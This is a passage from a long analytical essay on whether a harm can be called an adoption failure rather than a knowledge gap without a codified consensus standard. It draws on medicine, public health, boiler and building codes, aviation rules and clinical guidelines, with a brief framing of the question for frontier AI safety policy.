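# Whether a failure can be called an adoption failure without a codified standard, and what this means for frontier AI

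## Unknown precautions, unapplied precautions, and the claim to be tested

When a bridge falls or a patient dies on the operating table, the inquiry usually has to determine whether anyone knew how to prevent it. Sometimes nobody did. In other cases, engineers or doctors had known how for years, but the people in charge had not used that knowledge. Accident investigators, lawyers and public-health researchers all make this distinction, under various names, because the two findings call for different responses. How to make it is less clear in a field where nobody has yet written down what ought to be done. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, may be such a field.

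A precaution is a specific act or safeguard that would have prevented a harm or made it less likely, such as a smoke alarm in a hallway. A knowledge gap is a failure that happened because nobody knew of a precaution that would have worked. For example, an ash tree might die of a fungus that has just reached the country and for which no plant scientist has found a treatment. An adoption failure is a failure that happened because people did not apply a working precaution that they knew of and had available. For example, a family might sleep through the start of a fire because the smoke alarm has no battery, even though there are batteries in the kitchen drawer.

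A harm comes from a knowledge gap only if nobody knew of a precaution against it. If garden shops were selling a treatment that the gardener had never heard of, the tree died of an adoption failure, though perhaps an innocent one. The label describes how a harm came about and leaves open whether anyone is to blame.

### Ignorance, ineptitude and the particular case

Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine. In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), the philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre tried to explain why doctors err and when an error is culpable. They began with a view of error that they attributed to natural scientists. On this view, a scientist can go wrong only through ignorance or ineptitude. Ignorance means that the science of the day had not advanced far enough. Ineptitude means that the scientist, through wilfulness or negligence, violated scientific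 norms such as sound experimental design and the search for truth because of outside motives such as ambition, impatience or anxiety to do good.

They thought medical practice had inherited the same picture from pure science. On this view, if a drug does a patient drastic and unintended harm, either pharmacology had not yet discovered the side effect or the doctor who prescribed it failed to act on the best knowledge available. Likewise, if a surgeon is clumsy, either surgery as a whole has not mastered the technique or this surgeon has neglected to learn or use it.

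Gorovitz and MacIntyre set out the pair in order to argue that it was incomplete. Some individual things, which they called particulars, are so alike that general laws are enough to predict them, as with ice cubes, which all melt when heated. Physical law also governs everything that happens in a hurricane, but the storm's course depends on melting icebergs, sea temperatures and even flocks of migrating birds, and nobody can list in advance which of these will affect a particular storm. Perfect knowledge of one hurricane would require a complete description of the world. Patients, on their account, are more like hurricanes than like ice cubes. The generalisations that doctors rely on hold only "characteristically and for the most part", so a doctor who carefully applies the best generalisation there is may still injure the patient. They called this necessary fallibility, and argued that it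 would remain even for a doctor who knew every general truth that medicine could discover.

One may doubt that this is really separate from ignorance, since the forecaster may just lack data on the starting conditions. Gorovitz and MacIntyre anticipated this objection. They replied that talk of starting conditions suits a laboratory, where the experimenter has shut out the rest of the world, but that outside it nobody knows beforehand which conditions will turn out to be relevant. The reply works well for hurricanes but less well for their main medical example, smallpox vaccination, which by their figure had dangerous and perhaps fatal effects on one person in 1,200. They granted that some factors must distinguish the people who react badly from the rest, and that doctors did not know what those factors were. That sounds like ordinary ignorance, which research might reduce. Minogue (1982),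 in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, raised a different objection. The theory makes some medical error a necessary consequence of reasoning from past cases to new ones, and Minogue found the results counterintuitive enough to look for a different foundation.

Even if the border is blurred, the essay adds a warning that the simple division into unknown and unapplied precautions lacks. Some harms happen even though people applied every known precaution, and "injury is no proof of culpability", as Gorovitz and MacIntyre put it. Such a harm counts as a knowledge gap, since nobody knew of a precaution that would have worked in that instance, but more research may never close the gap entirely.

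The pair reached a much wider readership through the surgeon Atul Gawande's 2009 book *The Checklist Manifesto*. In the passages reprinted in The Week's *What medical mistakes can teach us about human error*, Gawande credits the two philosophers with the terms but changes the meaning of both halves of their theory. He uses "necessary fallibility" for things entirely beyond human capacity, whereas the 1975 essay found it in the care of every patient. Where control is within reach, he writes, there are only two reasons for failure, ignorance and ineptitude.

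Gawande also uses "ineptitude" more broadly than Gorovitz and MacIntyre, who tied the word to wilfulness and negligence. He applies it wherever the knowledge exists and people fail to apply it correctly, as when doctors forgot to ask what weapon had caused a stab wound. Heart attacks show how a problem can move from ignorance to ineptitude. In the 1950s doctors had little idea how to prevent or treat them. By the time Gawande wrote, there were at least a dozen effective ways to lower the risk and a range of treatments, but by his account the chance of a hospital handling a heart attack correctly and in time was below one half. He attributed this largely to complexity and proposed checklists as the remedy.

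He also noticed that the two labels provoke different feelings. People forgive a failure of ignorance if everyone did their best. They are furious when the knowledge existed but wasn't applied, and those harmed speak of negligence or heartlessness. The term "adoption failure" keeps Gawande's broad sense but drops the reproach, which someone would have to justify separately.

### The know-do gap

Public health calls this the "know-do gap". *Knowledge translation in global health*, a 2005 editorial by Pablos-Mendez, Chunharas and colleagues in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, describes it as the gap between what is known and what is done in practice, and as part of the reason poor children still die of preventable diseases for which cost-effective treatments exist. The World Health Organization held a meeting on the subject that October. Its report, *Bridging the "Know–Do" Gap*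 (2006), distinguishes between the gap from research to policy and the gap from knowledge to action. The barriers that participants listed included poor access to evidence and political or financial reasons for not acting on good evidence.

Childhood diarrhoea is a standard example of a known treatment going unused. According to the 2016 paper *Transforming Global Health by Improving the Science of Scale-Up*, it killed about 600,000 children in 2013. Oral rehydration, which costs pennies, would cut those deaths by over 90% if every child received it. Only around four in ten did. Rich countries also fail to apply what is known. Haines et al. (2004) cite a study of British primary care in which only around 40% of patients received prescriptions that followed the guidelines for four common conditions.

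These figures show that people are not applying a precaution, but not why. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the reasons, using surveys from Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. The surveys were collected between 2013 and 2015 and covered 2,212 sick children and the 852 health workers who treated them. Interviewers described imaginary patients to the health workers and asked what they would do, and observers then watched the same workers treat real children. The study sorted the cases into four groups by whether the health worker knew the recommended treatment and whether the child got it.

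Most health workers knew the right treatment, with 87% naming the right kind of drug for malaria and 77% the right treatment for dehydration. In the consultations, 76% of children diagnosed with malaria received the right kind of drug, and only 51% of those diagnosed with dehydration received the recommended kind of fluids. Across all the countries and conditions, lack of knowledge accounted for less than half of the departures from the guidelines. The pattern held in clinics that had the medicine in stock. The measure of knowledge is rough, since in 5% to 23% of cases health workers who had answered the test question wrongly went on to give the right treatment. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* found a similar gap with a different method, comparing doctors' answers about imaginary patients with the way the same doctors treated actors who posed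 as patients. The doctors managed 81% of the imaginary cases correctly, 45 percentage points more than with the actors.

Clarke-Deelder and colleagues use "knowledge gap" for a health worker who did not know the treatment. Almost none of their cases is a knowledge gap as defined above, which requires that nobody knew. WHO had introduced its guidelines for childhood illness in the mid-1990s, and all three countries had adopted them by 2003. If the medicine was available, it was an adoption failure whether a nurse had never learned the treatment or knew it and withheld it, although the first nurse needs teaching and the second needs something else.

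### What hangs on the label

A knowledge gap calls for research, while an adoption failure calls for measures that get people to use what others have already found, such as rules, incentives or enforcement. The diagnosis affects where money goes. Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007), in *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact*, examined grants for research on child mortality and found that 97% were for developing new technology rather than studying how to deliver existing technology and get people to use it. That split would be sensible if most child deaths came from knowledge gaps, but the diarrhoea figures suggest that deaths from at least one large cause mostly do not.

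If investigators mistake an adoption failure for a knowledge gap, funders pay for more studies while a cheap remedy goes unused. If they make the opposite mistake, regulators may require a precaution that nobody has shown to work, and individuals may be blamed for not using one that was unavailable to them. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened, makes investigators more prone to this second mistake.

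Correctly identifying an adoption failure does not settle the remedy in detail. The three African governments had already adopted written guidelines, and many health workers still did not follow them. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues point to earlier evidence that further training has limited effects, and that payments for good performance have improved care in some places but not others. They also describe an experiment in India on why health workers seldom prescribe oral rehydration. Most carers wanted it for their children, but the health workers believed that most did not, and this misperception explained 42% of the shortfall in prescriptions. It took research to find this misperception, which a rule would not have revealed, so an adoption failure can also call for research, though of a different kind.

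Neither more laboratory work nor more enforcement will remove failures that come from necessary fallibility. Gorovitz and MacIntyre wanted doctors to keep systematic records of their errors, so that everyone could see how far medical prediction can be trusted. They also sketched, without endorsing it, a scheme that would compensate injured patients whether or not anyone was at fault.

### The precondition claim

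In the African study, the researchers could count adoption failures because they had a written guideline to count against. Some people generalise this into the precondition claim, which is that a failure may be called an adoption failure only if codified consensus practice already required the missing precaution. Codified consensus practice means precautions that a field has written down in advance, agreed through a recognised procedure, and made specific enough to check conduct against. Building codes, airworthiness rules and clinical guidelines are the usual examples.

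Under this claim, the fire in the home of the family with the silent smoke alarm was an adoption failure if the local housing code required a working alarm. If the town had no such code and no other agreed standard covered the house, the fire was not an adoption failure, even though the family, the alarm and the batteries in the drawer were the same. The claim has three readings, which differ on what the written standard is supposed to contribute, and how odd this result seems depends on the reading.

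Gorovitz and MacIntyre made a related claim in their 1975 essay. They treated malpractice as a breach of the canons of good practice and wanted the medical profession to specify those canons as well as it could. Whether a doctor had followed them would then be a simple matter of fact, regardless of whether the patient later recovered or declined. But their subject was malpractice, which is a matter of blame, and they did not say that a remedy becomes known only once a profession has written it down. They held their doctor with the harmful drug to "the best knowledge available", whether or not it appears in a guideline.

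The claim matters for frontier AI because people disagree about the main obstacle to safety. Some researchers think it is technical, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable model pursues the aims its developers intended, or how to check reliably that it does. Others think that companies already have useful measures, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, guarding models against theft, giving outside evaluators proper access and delaying a launch when the results are bad, but that competition keeps companies from applying them fully. Many people hold a mix of these views. Those who hold the first tend to favour research, while those who hold the second tend to favour regulation, and they would explain a serious accident differently. If the precondition claim is right, the second group could call the accident an adoption failure only if a codified and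 agreed standard for frontier AI already required the missing measure. Otherwise, it would be enough to show that the developer knew of a working measure and could have used it.

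## What makes a practice codified and agreed: building codes, airworthiness rules and clinical guidelines

The precondition claim, that there can be no adoption failure without a codified standard, depends on being able to tell codified consensus practice from popular good advice. Building codes, airworthiness rules and clinical guidelines are made in different ways, but in all three fields practitioners knew and used some precautions long before anyone collected them into rules. The same was true of steam boilers, and engineers and insurers documented the change well.

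### How boiler practice became a code

A steam boiler is a closed vessel under pressure, and if its shell gives way, the explosion can tear through a building. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, the year engineers founded the society, and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. By 1890 the country had about 100,000 boilers, and a typical one ran at 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* had already proposed compulsory inspection in 1869, with licence fees from boiler owners to pay for it.

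Some boiler precautions were written down before any state had a general boiler code. Massachusetts law required a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and lets the steam escape if the water in the boiler falls too low. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company drew up the "Hartford Standards" in 1888. According to Brennan's *The History of the National Board*, the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications.

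On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in the R. B. Grover & Company shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed, fire destroyed the rest, and 58 people died. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) gives a detailed account in The Locomotive, the Hartford company's magazine. Hartford had insured the boiler, and its inspector had passed it less than three months earlier, so the company had an interest in showing that nobody could have found the defect. But the five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed with it on the essential points. The shell was made of curved plates with overlapping, riveted edges, and a crack had apparently grown from the hidden face of the overlap, where no known test could find it. The fusible plug had not melted, which showed that the boiler had enough water. The district attorney found no evidence of criminal responsibility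 and said that the person morally responsible was whoever had devised this type of boiler.

After a second explosion, at a shoe factory in Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded action. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Ohio and several cities then passed laws modelled on those of Massachusetts. In 1911 ASME formed a committee to write rules for the whole country. ASME records that its president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed the project, and that John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Manufacturers, users and government agencies all took part. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a single book of 114 small pages on how to build stationary boilers and how much pressure to allow in them.

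Not everyone agreed with the code. Some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and railway managers wanted inspection requirements of their own. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in making boilers, accused ASME of underhand dealing and of trying to sabotage his company. Some of the engineering was also unsettled when the committee wrote the code. In *The Causes of Boiler Explosions*, a 1912 paper in Scientific American, S. F. Jeter told the manufacturers' association that the shape of the joint could not be the only cause of hidden cracks, because many overlapping joints never cracked and some joints of the rival type, the butt joint, had. He added that engineers were still designing the reinforcement around boiler openings by rule of thumb.

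ASME is a private society, so its code has legal force only where a government gives it some. The Massachusetts board now does this through a regulation that names the 2019 edition instead of repeating its text, so a later edition will not bind anyone there until the board amends the regulation. South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which works for uniform inspection across states, the effort took thirty years and nineteen failed bills, and most of the opposition came from commercial users of pressure equipment. The twentieth bill became law in 2005, after its supporters agreed to leave out pressure vessels other than boilers. While the bill was in the legislature, a boiler explosion in Columbia killed an operator named Tommy Jarvis. The act requires new boilers to follow the ASME code or another nationally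 recognised one, orders yearly inspections of high-pressure boilers, and allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation.

South Carolina therefore had a detailed national code available for ninety years but no state law to enforce it. The precondition claim does not require a law, so a South Carolina factory owner who ignored the ASME code in 1990 could have been responsible for an adoption failure without breaking any state boiler law.

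Boilers became much safer. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives 127 deaths from boiler and pressure vessel accidents in North America over the ten years from 1992, or just under 13 a year. The Brockton explosion alone killed more than four times that yearly average. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards for the improvement. They probably deserve much of the credit, but steel, welding and methods for finding hidden cracks improved over the same decades, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the code.

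### What consensus means

Standards bodies formally define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but unanimity is not necessary. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) reproduces this definition from *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a joint guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The guide is still current after a review in 2024.

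The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards in the United States, defines consensus a little differently, as substantial agreement among the "directly and materially interested parties" (ANSI, 2025). This requires more than a simple majority, and every objection must be considered and an effort made to resolve it.

The ISO definition depends on whether any important group is still opposed, while ANSI relies more on a vote. ANSI's example of a suitable rule requires a majority of the committee to take part, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, to be in favour. In a committee of 30, if 16 members take part and four of them abstain, eight votes in favour are enough.

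The vote alone would show only weak agreement, but ANSI has other safeguards. Its historical test of balance for safety standards is that no single interest group, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the committee's seats. The committee must answer each objector in writing and give reasons. Members must see any unresolved objections so that they can change their votes, and anyone harmed by a procedural mistake can appeal. Under the ordinary schedule, the committee must revise or reaffirm a standard within five years of approval, and approval lapses after ten years even if the committee has obtained an extension. Committees may put some mature standards on a slower schedule, but not those concerned with safety or health.

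By these tests, Parker's fury alone would not have stopped the boiler code from being a consensus standard. The manufacturers who opposed pressure limits are a harder case, because they might have been an important part of the interests concerned.

These requirements don't include showing that a precaution works. Committee members may discuss evidence and base their votes on it, but under these rules a balanced committee that answered every objection could still approve a useless precaution.

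### Building codes

The United States has no national building code. The International Code Council, a non-profit association, publishes model codes, which states and cities can turn into law. Under the council's procedure, set out in *The Code Development Process*, anyone may propose a change, such as requiring an alarm in every garage, and anyone who attends the hearing may testify for or against it. A committee must consider all the views and the cost of the change. It then decides by simple majority whether to approve, modify or reject the proposal, and records its reasons. Public safety officials hold a third of the committee's seats, and members may not vote where they have a conflict of interest.

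According to the International Code Council's *ICC CDP How It Works*, the committee now holds two hearings, so the marshal could revise the proposal after the first. A public comment hearing and then an online vote follow. The final voters work for government agencies that protect public health and safety, and the Council's older brochure on the process states that they have no financial stake in the result. An alarm manufacturer may propose changes, testify and sit on the committee, but it cannot vote at the last stage. Under ANSI's procedure, by contrast, industry representatives belong to the body that gives final approval. The cycle takes three years. For the 2027 codes, the committee hearings took place in 2024 and 2025, and the public comment hearings and final vote fall in 2026, according to PHCPPros' *The International Code Council's New Code Development Process*.

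Even if the marshal wins, the new rule binds nobody until a state or city adopts the new edition, and it may strike out or add provisions. Neighbouring towns can therefore use different editions. Once a town has adopted the rule, a builder submits plans, the building department checks them against the code and issues a permit, and inspectors visit during construction. The town can refuse to let anyone occupy a building that fails the final inspection. New requirements generally apply only to new buildings and major alterations, so an older house may lawfully have no alarm in its garage.

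### Airworthiness rules

The main American standard for large passenger aircraft is Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces. The FAA publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then issues a final rule with its answers to the main comments. Manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and others often help draft proposals through advisory committees, but the FAA decides. It must consider objections but may overrule them, so if consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, an airworthiness rule does not require it. Under that definition, these rules can be a model of codified consensus practice only if public rulemaking is accepted as a recognised procedure in its own right.

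A manufacturer needs a type certificate for each new design, and to get one it must show that the design meets Part 25. The method it uses to show this is called the means of compliance. One rule requires that everyone on a full aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats be able to get out within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. The manufacturer can demonstrate this by evacuating volunteers with half the exits out of use, or persuade the FAA to accept a combination of testing and analysis. Other rules are less concrete, such as the requirement that a catastrophic system failure be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance, published as an advisory circular, interprets this as a probability of roughly one in a billion per flight hour and describes ways to calculate it. A manufacturer may use those methods or propose others.

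When an aircraft design has a new feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA issues special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design meant to give the same level of safety as those rules. It did this in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, because its battery rules were written when aircraft carried other types. The FAA still sets special conditions before the aircraft enters service, but it writes them for one applicant, often with little operating experience to draw on.

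The rules that apply to a new design are generally those in force when the manufacturer applied for the certificate, so two aircraft flying today may have had to meet different versions of Part 25. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive for aircraft already in service. The directive might require airlines to inspect or replace a part by a certain date. It is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply with an applicable directive. In urgent cases, the FAA can issue a directive first and take comments afterwards.

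### Clinical guidelines

To write a guideline, a medical society or health agency first appoints a panel, usually of doctors and research specialists and sometimes including patients. The panel frames narrow questions, such as whether a certain drug prevents strokes better than no treatment in people over 80. Researchers then carry out a systematic review. They decide in advance how to search and which studies will qualify, then find all the qualifying studies, judge their quality and, where it makes sense, combine the results.

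Many panels, including those of the World Health Organization, then rate the evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, while evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have a serious risk of bias, disagree with one another, address a somewhat different question from the panel's or give imprecise results, or if some findings seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

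Suppose several good trials find that the stroke drug works, but all the patients were under 70. The panel might lower the rating from high to moderate, because its question is about people over 80. If the combined result were also compatible with no benefit, the panel might lower the rating again, to low.

The panel separately judges how strongly to recommend the treatment. It considers the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, what patients value, and often cost. A strong recommendation means nearly all informed patients would want the treatment. A weak one, which many panels call conditional, means patients could reasonably choose differently. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment despite weak evidence if the patient is likely to die without it and it has little downside, as when someone on a blood thinner has bleeding in the brain and doctors can reverse the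 drug.

Guideline panels settle disagreements by discussion or a vote, under rules that vary between organisations. Some organisations update their guidelines on a schedule, and others when important new trials appear. Enforcement is looser than for building codes or airworthiness rules. Hospitals may audit their doctors against a guideline, insurers may tie payment to it, and a court may consider it in a malpractice case, but a doctor can usually depart from it for a good reason. The African health workers who gave the wrong treatment had no equivalent of a building inspector to stop them.

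### Five features

A codified consensus practice is, by definition, written in advance, agreed through a recognised procedure and detailed enough to check. The established examples commonly have two more features that the definition doesn't require. The document identifies who has to act, and there are data showing that the precaution reduces harm, not just agreement that it is sensible.

A standard written before an accident protects the people involved from being judged in hindsight, because it shows what their field expected of them at the time. The standard that applies depends on the date of the conduct as well as the date of the harm. An inspector would judge an old house by the edition of the building code in force when it was built, and the FAA would judge an aircraft design by the rules that applied to its certificate.

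A text is checkable if two informed people looking at the same conduct would agree on whether it complied. The 90-second evacuation rule meets that test fairly well, while "extremely improbable" comes close only with the advisory circular. Changing "shall" to "should" can affect whether a text is checkable, and ANSI treats that change in a draft as substantive, so the committee must put it out for public comment again. Compliance with a weak clinical recommendation is also hard to check, because a doctor who discusses the stroke drug with a patient and then does not prescribe it may have followed the guideline perfectly.

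To be useful for assigning responsibility, a rule must also specify who has to act. "Boilers should be inspected" doesn't make clear whether the maker, the owner or the state should inspect them. The South Carolina act requires owners and operators to file evidence of inspection.

| Feature | Model building codes | Airworthiness rules | Clinical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written before the event | Yes, though older buildings generally follow older editions | Yes, with special conditions for novel designs | Often, but many medical situations have no guideline |
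| Agreed by a recognised procedure | Yes, through open hearings and a final vote by officials | Yes, through public comment, though the agency may overrule objections | Usually, through a panel whose rules vary by organisation |
| Specific enough to check | Mostly | Mostly, sometimes only with the help of guidance | Strong recommendations often are, weak ones much less |
| Addressed to someone | Yes, to builders and owners once a government adopts the code | Yes, to manufacturers and operators | Yes, to clinicians, who may depart from it for good reason |
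| Backed by evidence of effectiveness | Uneven, mostly from tests and past failures | Uneven, mostly from tests, analysis and accident investigations | Rated openly, and often low |

Clinical guidelines are the least strictly enforced of the three but the most explicit about the strength of their evidence. Building codes do not normally record how sure the committee was that a requirement saves lives. Many requirements are supported by fire tests and engineering calculations, but measures such as wider staircases are not tested in randomized trials. Part 25 is similar, although a new rule usually comes with an official estimate of its costs and benefits. All three can therefore contain precautions that everyone accepted but that do little good.

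### Cases near the border

Custom, meaning what practitioners usually do, falls outside the definition when nobody has written it down. That may be sensible, because a custom shows only what people do, which may or may not be good practice. To make a cylinder, boiler makers ran a steel plate through rollers, which left the last few inches straight, and they customarily hammered that edge into shape cold. In 1897 American Machinist reported that a boiler explosion in Rochester, New York, had killed two men, one of them a Hartford inspector. Hartford's president blamed a hidden crack of the same type as the one later suspected at Brockton, and he thought the hammering started such cracks.

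Published advice, such as a textbook, is harder to classify. The Hartford company had published an article on the danger twice in its magazine. The article recommended bending each end of the plate to the right curve before rolling it, and Hartford's president said that the company had sent printed information to boiler makers throughout the country. The advice was in print eight years before Brockton and was specific enough for a foreman to check. But it was one company's opinion, and no committee of makers, users and officials had examined it. The evidence behind it came from cracked plates and visits to workshops, and Jeter was still listing several possible causes in 1912. The article was not codified consensus practice, although any boiler maker who read it would have learned of a precaution that might well have worked.

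A single firm's internal rule can be more exact than a national standard. Hartford's own specification set two requirements that a laboratory could test. Boiler steel exposed to the fire had a maximum strength, because very strong steel tends to be brittle, and a sample had to stretch by a quarter of its length before breaking. An internal rule is useful evidence of what the firm knew, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the firm agreed. A note in the guide published by ISO (1976) gives "company standard" as an example of a document that may not meet the definition of a standard. The Hartford Standards came closer to meeting it in 1889, when the manufacturers' association adopted them, because a whole trade had then accepted them. However, the association represented makers, and a committee with only makers on it would fail ANSI's test of balance.

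An accident investigator usually addresses a recommendation to a particular organisation and often specifies a precise action. When the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the FAA after a crash, the FAA has to reply in writing but doesn't have to agree. The recommendation rests on the investigators' judgement, often about a single accident, and becomes codified practice only if the FAA turns it into a rule or directive. It comes too late for the accident that prompted it, and although it gives written warning before the next one, it still lacks the agreement that the definition requires.

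In certain circumstances, ANSI's rules let a committee issue a provisional standard, which falls somewhere between a recommendation and a full standard. This takes a two-week ballot and the approval of two-thirds of those voting. The committee does not have to try to resolve the comments it receives or offer a right of appeal beforehand. The provisional standard lapses within two years unless the ordinary process confirms it. It probably counts as codified consensus practice, since a recognised body has approved it by a recognised procedure, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than a standard that has survived objections.

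Sometimes two bodies in the same field publish conflicting guidelines. In 2015 the American Cancer Society recommended that women at average risk have a mammogram every year from the age of 45 to 54. A year later the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive care, recommended one every two years from 50 to 74 and left the decision before 50 to each woman and her doctor. Both bodies had reviewed the evidence carefully. A doctor who did not offer a mammogram to a woman of 47 in 2017 departed from the Cancer Society's guideline, but the Task Force set no fixed schedule for women of that age, so it would be hard to say that the field had agreed on the precaution.

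Neither body, though, would have defended leaving a woman of 60 without a mammogram for ten years. Their guidelines overlapped, and they agreed within the overlap even though the field had not settled on one document. The test for codified consensus practice therefore has to apply to one precaution at a time, because a field can have such a practice for some precautions and not for others.

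## The argument that an unapplied precaution needs a settled standard

The argument for the precondition claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a harm an adoption failure is to assert that a precaution existed, that people knew it worked, that it was open to this actor, and that this actor owed it.
2. Each of these assertions needs a reference point fixed before the event. Otherwise hindsight supplies one.
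3. Only codified consensus practice provides such a reference point.
4. So without codified consensus practice, nobody is justified in calling a harm an adoption failure.

A timber footbridge might collapse because its posts stand in wet soil and rot. A builder can prevent this by standing each post on a metal shoe that keeps the wood clear of the ground. By the first premise, an investigator who calls the collapse an adoption failure claims that such shoes existed, that people knew they stopped rot, that this builder could have bought and fitted them, and that fitting them was the builder's job rather than, say, the landowner's.

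The assertion about whose job it was goes beyond the definition of an adoption failure, which does not mention duty. A defender might reply that the word "failure" implies that somebody should have acted, but a man who lives alone can fail to put a battery in his own smoke alarm without owing that to anyone. Without the assertion about duty, the other three are matters of fact, and a written standard is useful only as evidence for them.

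### Which premise carries the weight

Most people could accept that an investigator should judge conduct by something that existed before the accident. That alone would not make a code necessary, because textbooks, test results, letters of warning, and articles can also predate an accident. The Hartford boiler insurers, for example, published an article on cold-hammered plates eight years before the Brockton explosion. The argument therefore depends on the premise that codified consensus practice is the only suitable reference point.

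The best defence of that premise is that other records are so plentiful that they contain warnings about nearly everything. After a collapse, an investigator who searches the engineering literature will probably find an article that recommended the missing precaution, and may pass over fifty that recommended something else. The article is older than the accident, but the investigator chose it afterwards, so the choice still depends on hindsight. A code leaves much less room for this, because a committee has already weighed the rival recommendations and the investigator has to take the text as it stands.

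This defence works well when the precaution was found by searching a large literature. It is weaker when a record ties the precaution to the people involved, such as a memo about rotting posts in the builder's own files. People have also sometimes known of a precaution, and been able to use it, before any rule required it. A code is good evidence that people had heard of a precaution and agreed on it, but not that the precaution works, and some codes have been wrong.

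### The evidence on hindsight

The premise about hindsight has some experimental support. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments. In one, telling people how a situation had turned out raised their estimate of how likely that outcome had been, whether or not the report was true. It also changed which facts seemed relevant to them, and they were largely unaware of the effect. In the other two, people overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and what other people had actually known without it. Accident investigators always know the outcome when they judge what other people knew before the accident.

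Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and others repeated one of the experiments with 890 people in 2021 and found a substantial average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The database records the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures.

Even if the psychological effect is smaller than Fischhoff thought, there is a second reason to believe the premise. Before the footbridge fell, its builder had dozens of joints, boards and posts to worry about, and a limited budget. Afterwards, the investigator looks only at the post that rotted. An investigator who remembered exactly what people believed at the time could still forget how many other precautions needed the same money.

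### Two towns and one bridge

Suppose that one firm builds the same footbridge in two towns, Upton and Marsh End. The foreman knows that posts rot in wet soil, but in both towns he leaves out the protective metal shoes to save a day's work. Upton's building code requires the shoes. Marsh End is in another country, where no government, trade body or engineering society has published a standard for footbridges. Eight years later both bridges fall, and somebody dies in each town.

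Under the precondition claim, an investigator can call the Upton collapse an adoption failure, but not the Marsh End collapse. How reasonable this is depends on whether the claim is about what kind of failure it was, what an investigator can justifiably say about it, or whom people may blame for it.

The argument is hard to believe as a claim about what the failure was. The rot, the foreman's knowledge and the price of the shoes were the same in both towns. If the argument were right, the Marsh End collapse would be neither an adoption failure nor the result of a knowledge gap. A code might be a good way to make the town's builders fit the shoes, but it would be odd if Marsh End had to adopt one before it could suffer the kind of failure the code is meant to prevent. A defender could insist that "adoption" means only the adoption of a written standard, but that would make the claim true by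 definition, and people would need another term for what happened at Marsh End.

The claim is more plausible as a rule about what an investigator may say. Upton's inspector can see from the code's page on timber posts that the precaution was known and that the town expected builders to manage it. Marsh End's inspector has to look further. If she finds a hardware catalogue from the year of construction that offers metal shoes "to stop posts rotting", and evidence that the shoes worked, she also has good grounds for the label. If a fire has destroyed all the records and she has only her own feeling that everybody knows about rot, she should hold back, because hindsight alone could produce that feeling. The label would still be true, but she wouldn't be entitled to use it. On this reading, an inspector needs a codified standard only when she has no other evidence.

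A code matters most for blame. Because Upton published its requirements, a foreman there who had never heard of rot would still be at fault for not reading them. In Marsh End, the same ignorance might be a fair excuse, and a fine would be hard to justify because nobody had announced a rule for the foreman to break. But the actual foreman knew about the rot and skipped the precaution, which saved him a day. The lack of a code would not lead many of the victim's relatives to forgive him.

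These readings are easy to confuse. A court may have good reason not to punish the Marsh End firm, but the collapse could still be an adoption failure. The town could punish nobody and still learn that its builders had been leaving out a known precaution.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, is one of the best cases for the claim, because investigators could compare what the engineers built with a code already in force. The walkways crossed the lobby at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, both fell into a crowd. The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the cause. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, reported 113 deaths and 186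 injuries. A court later put the death toll at 114.

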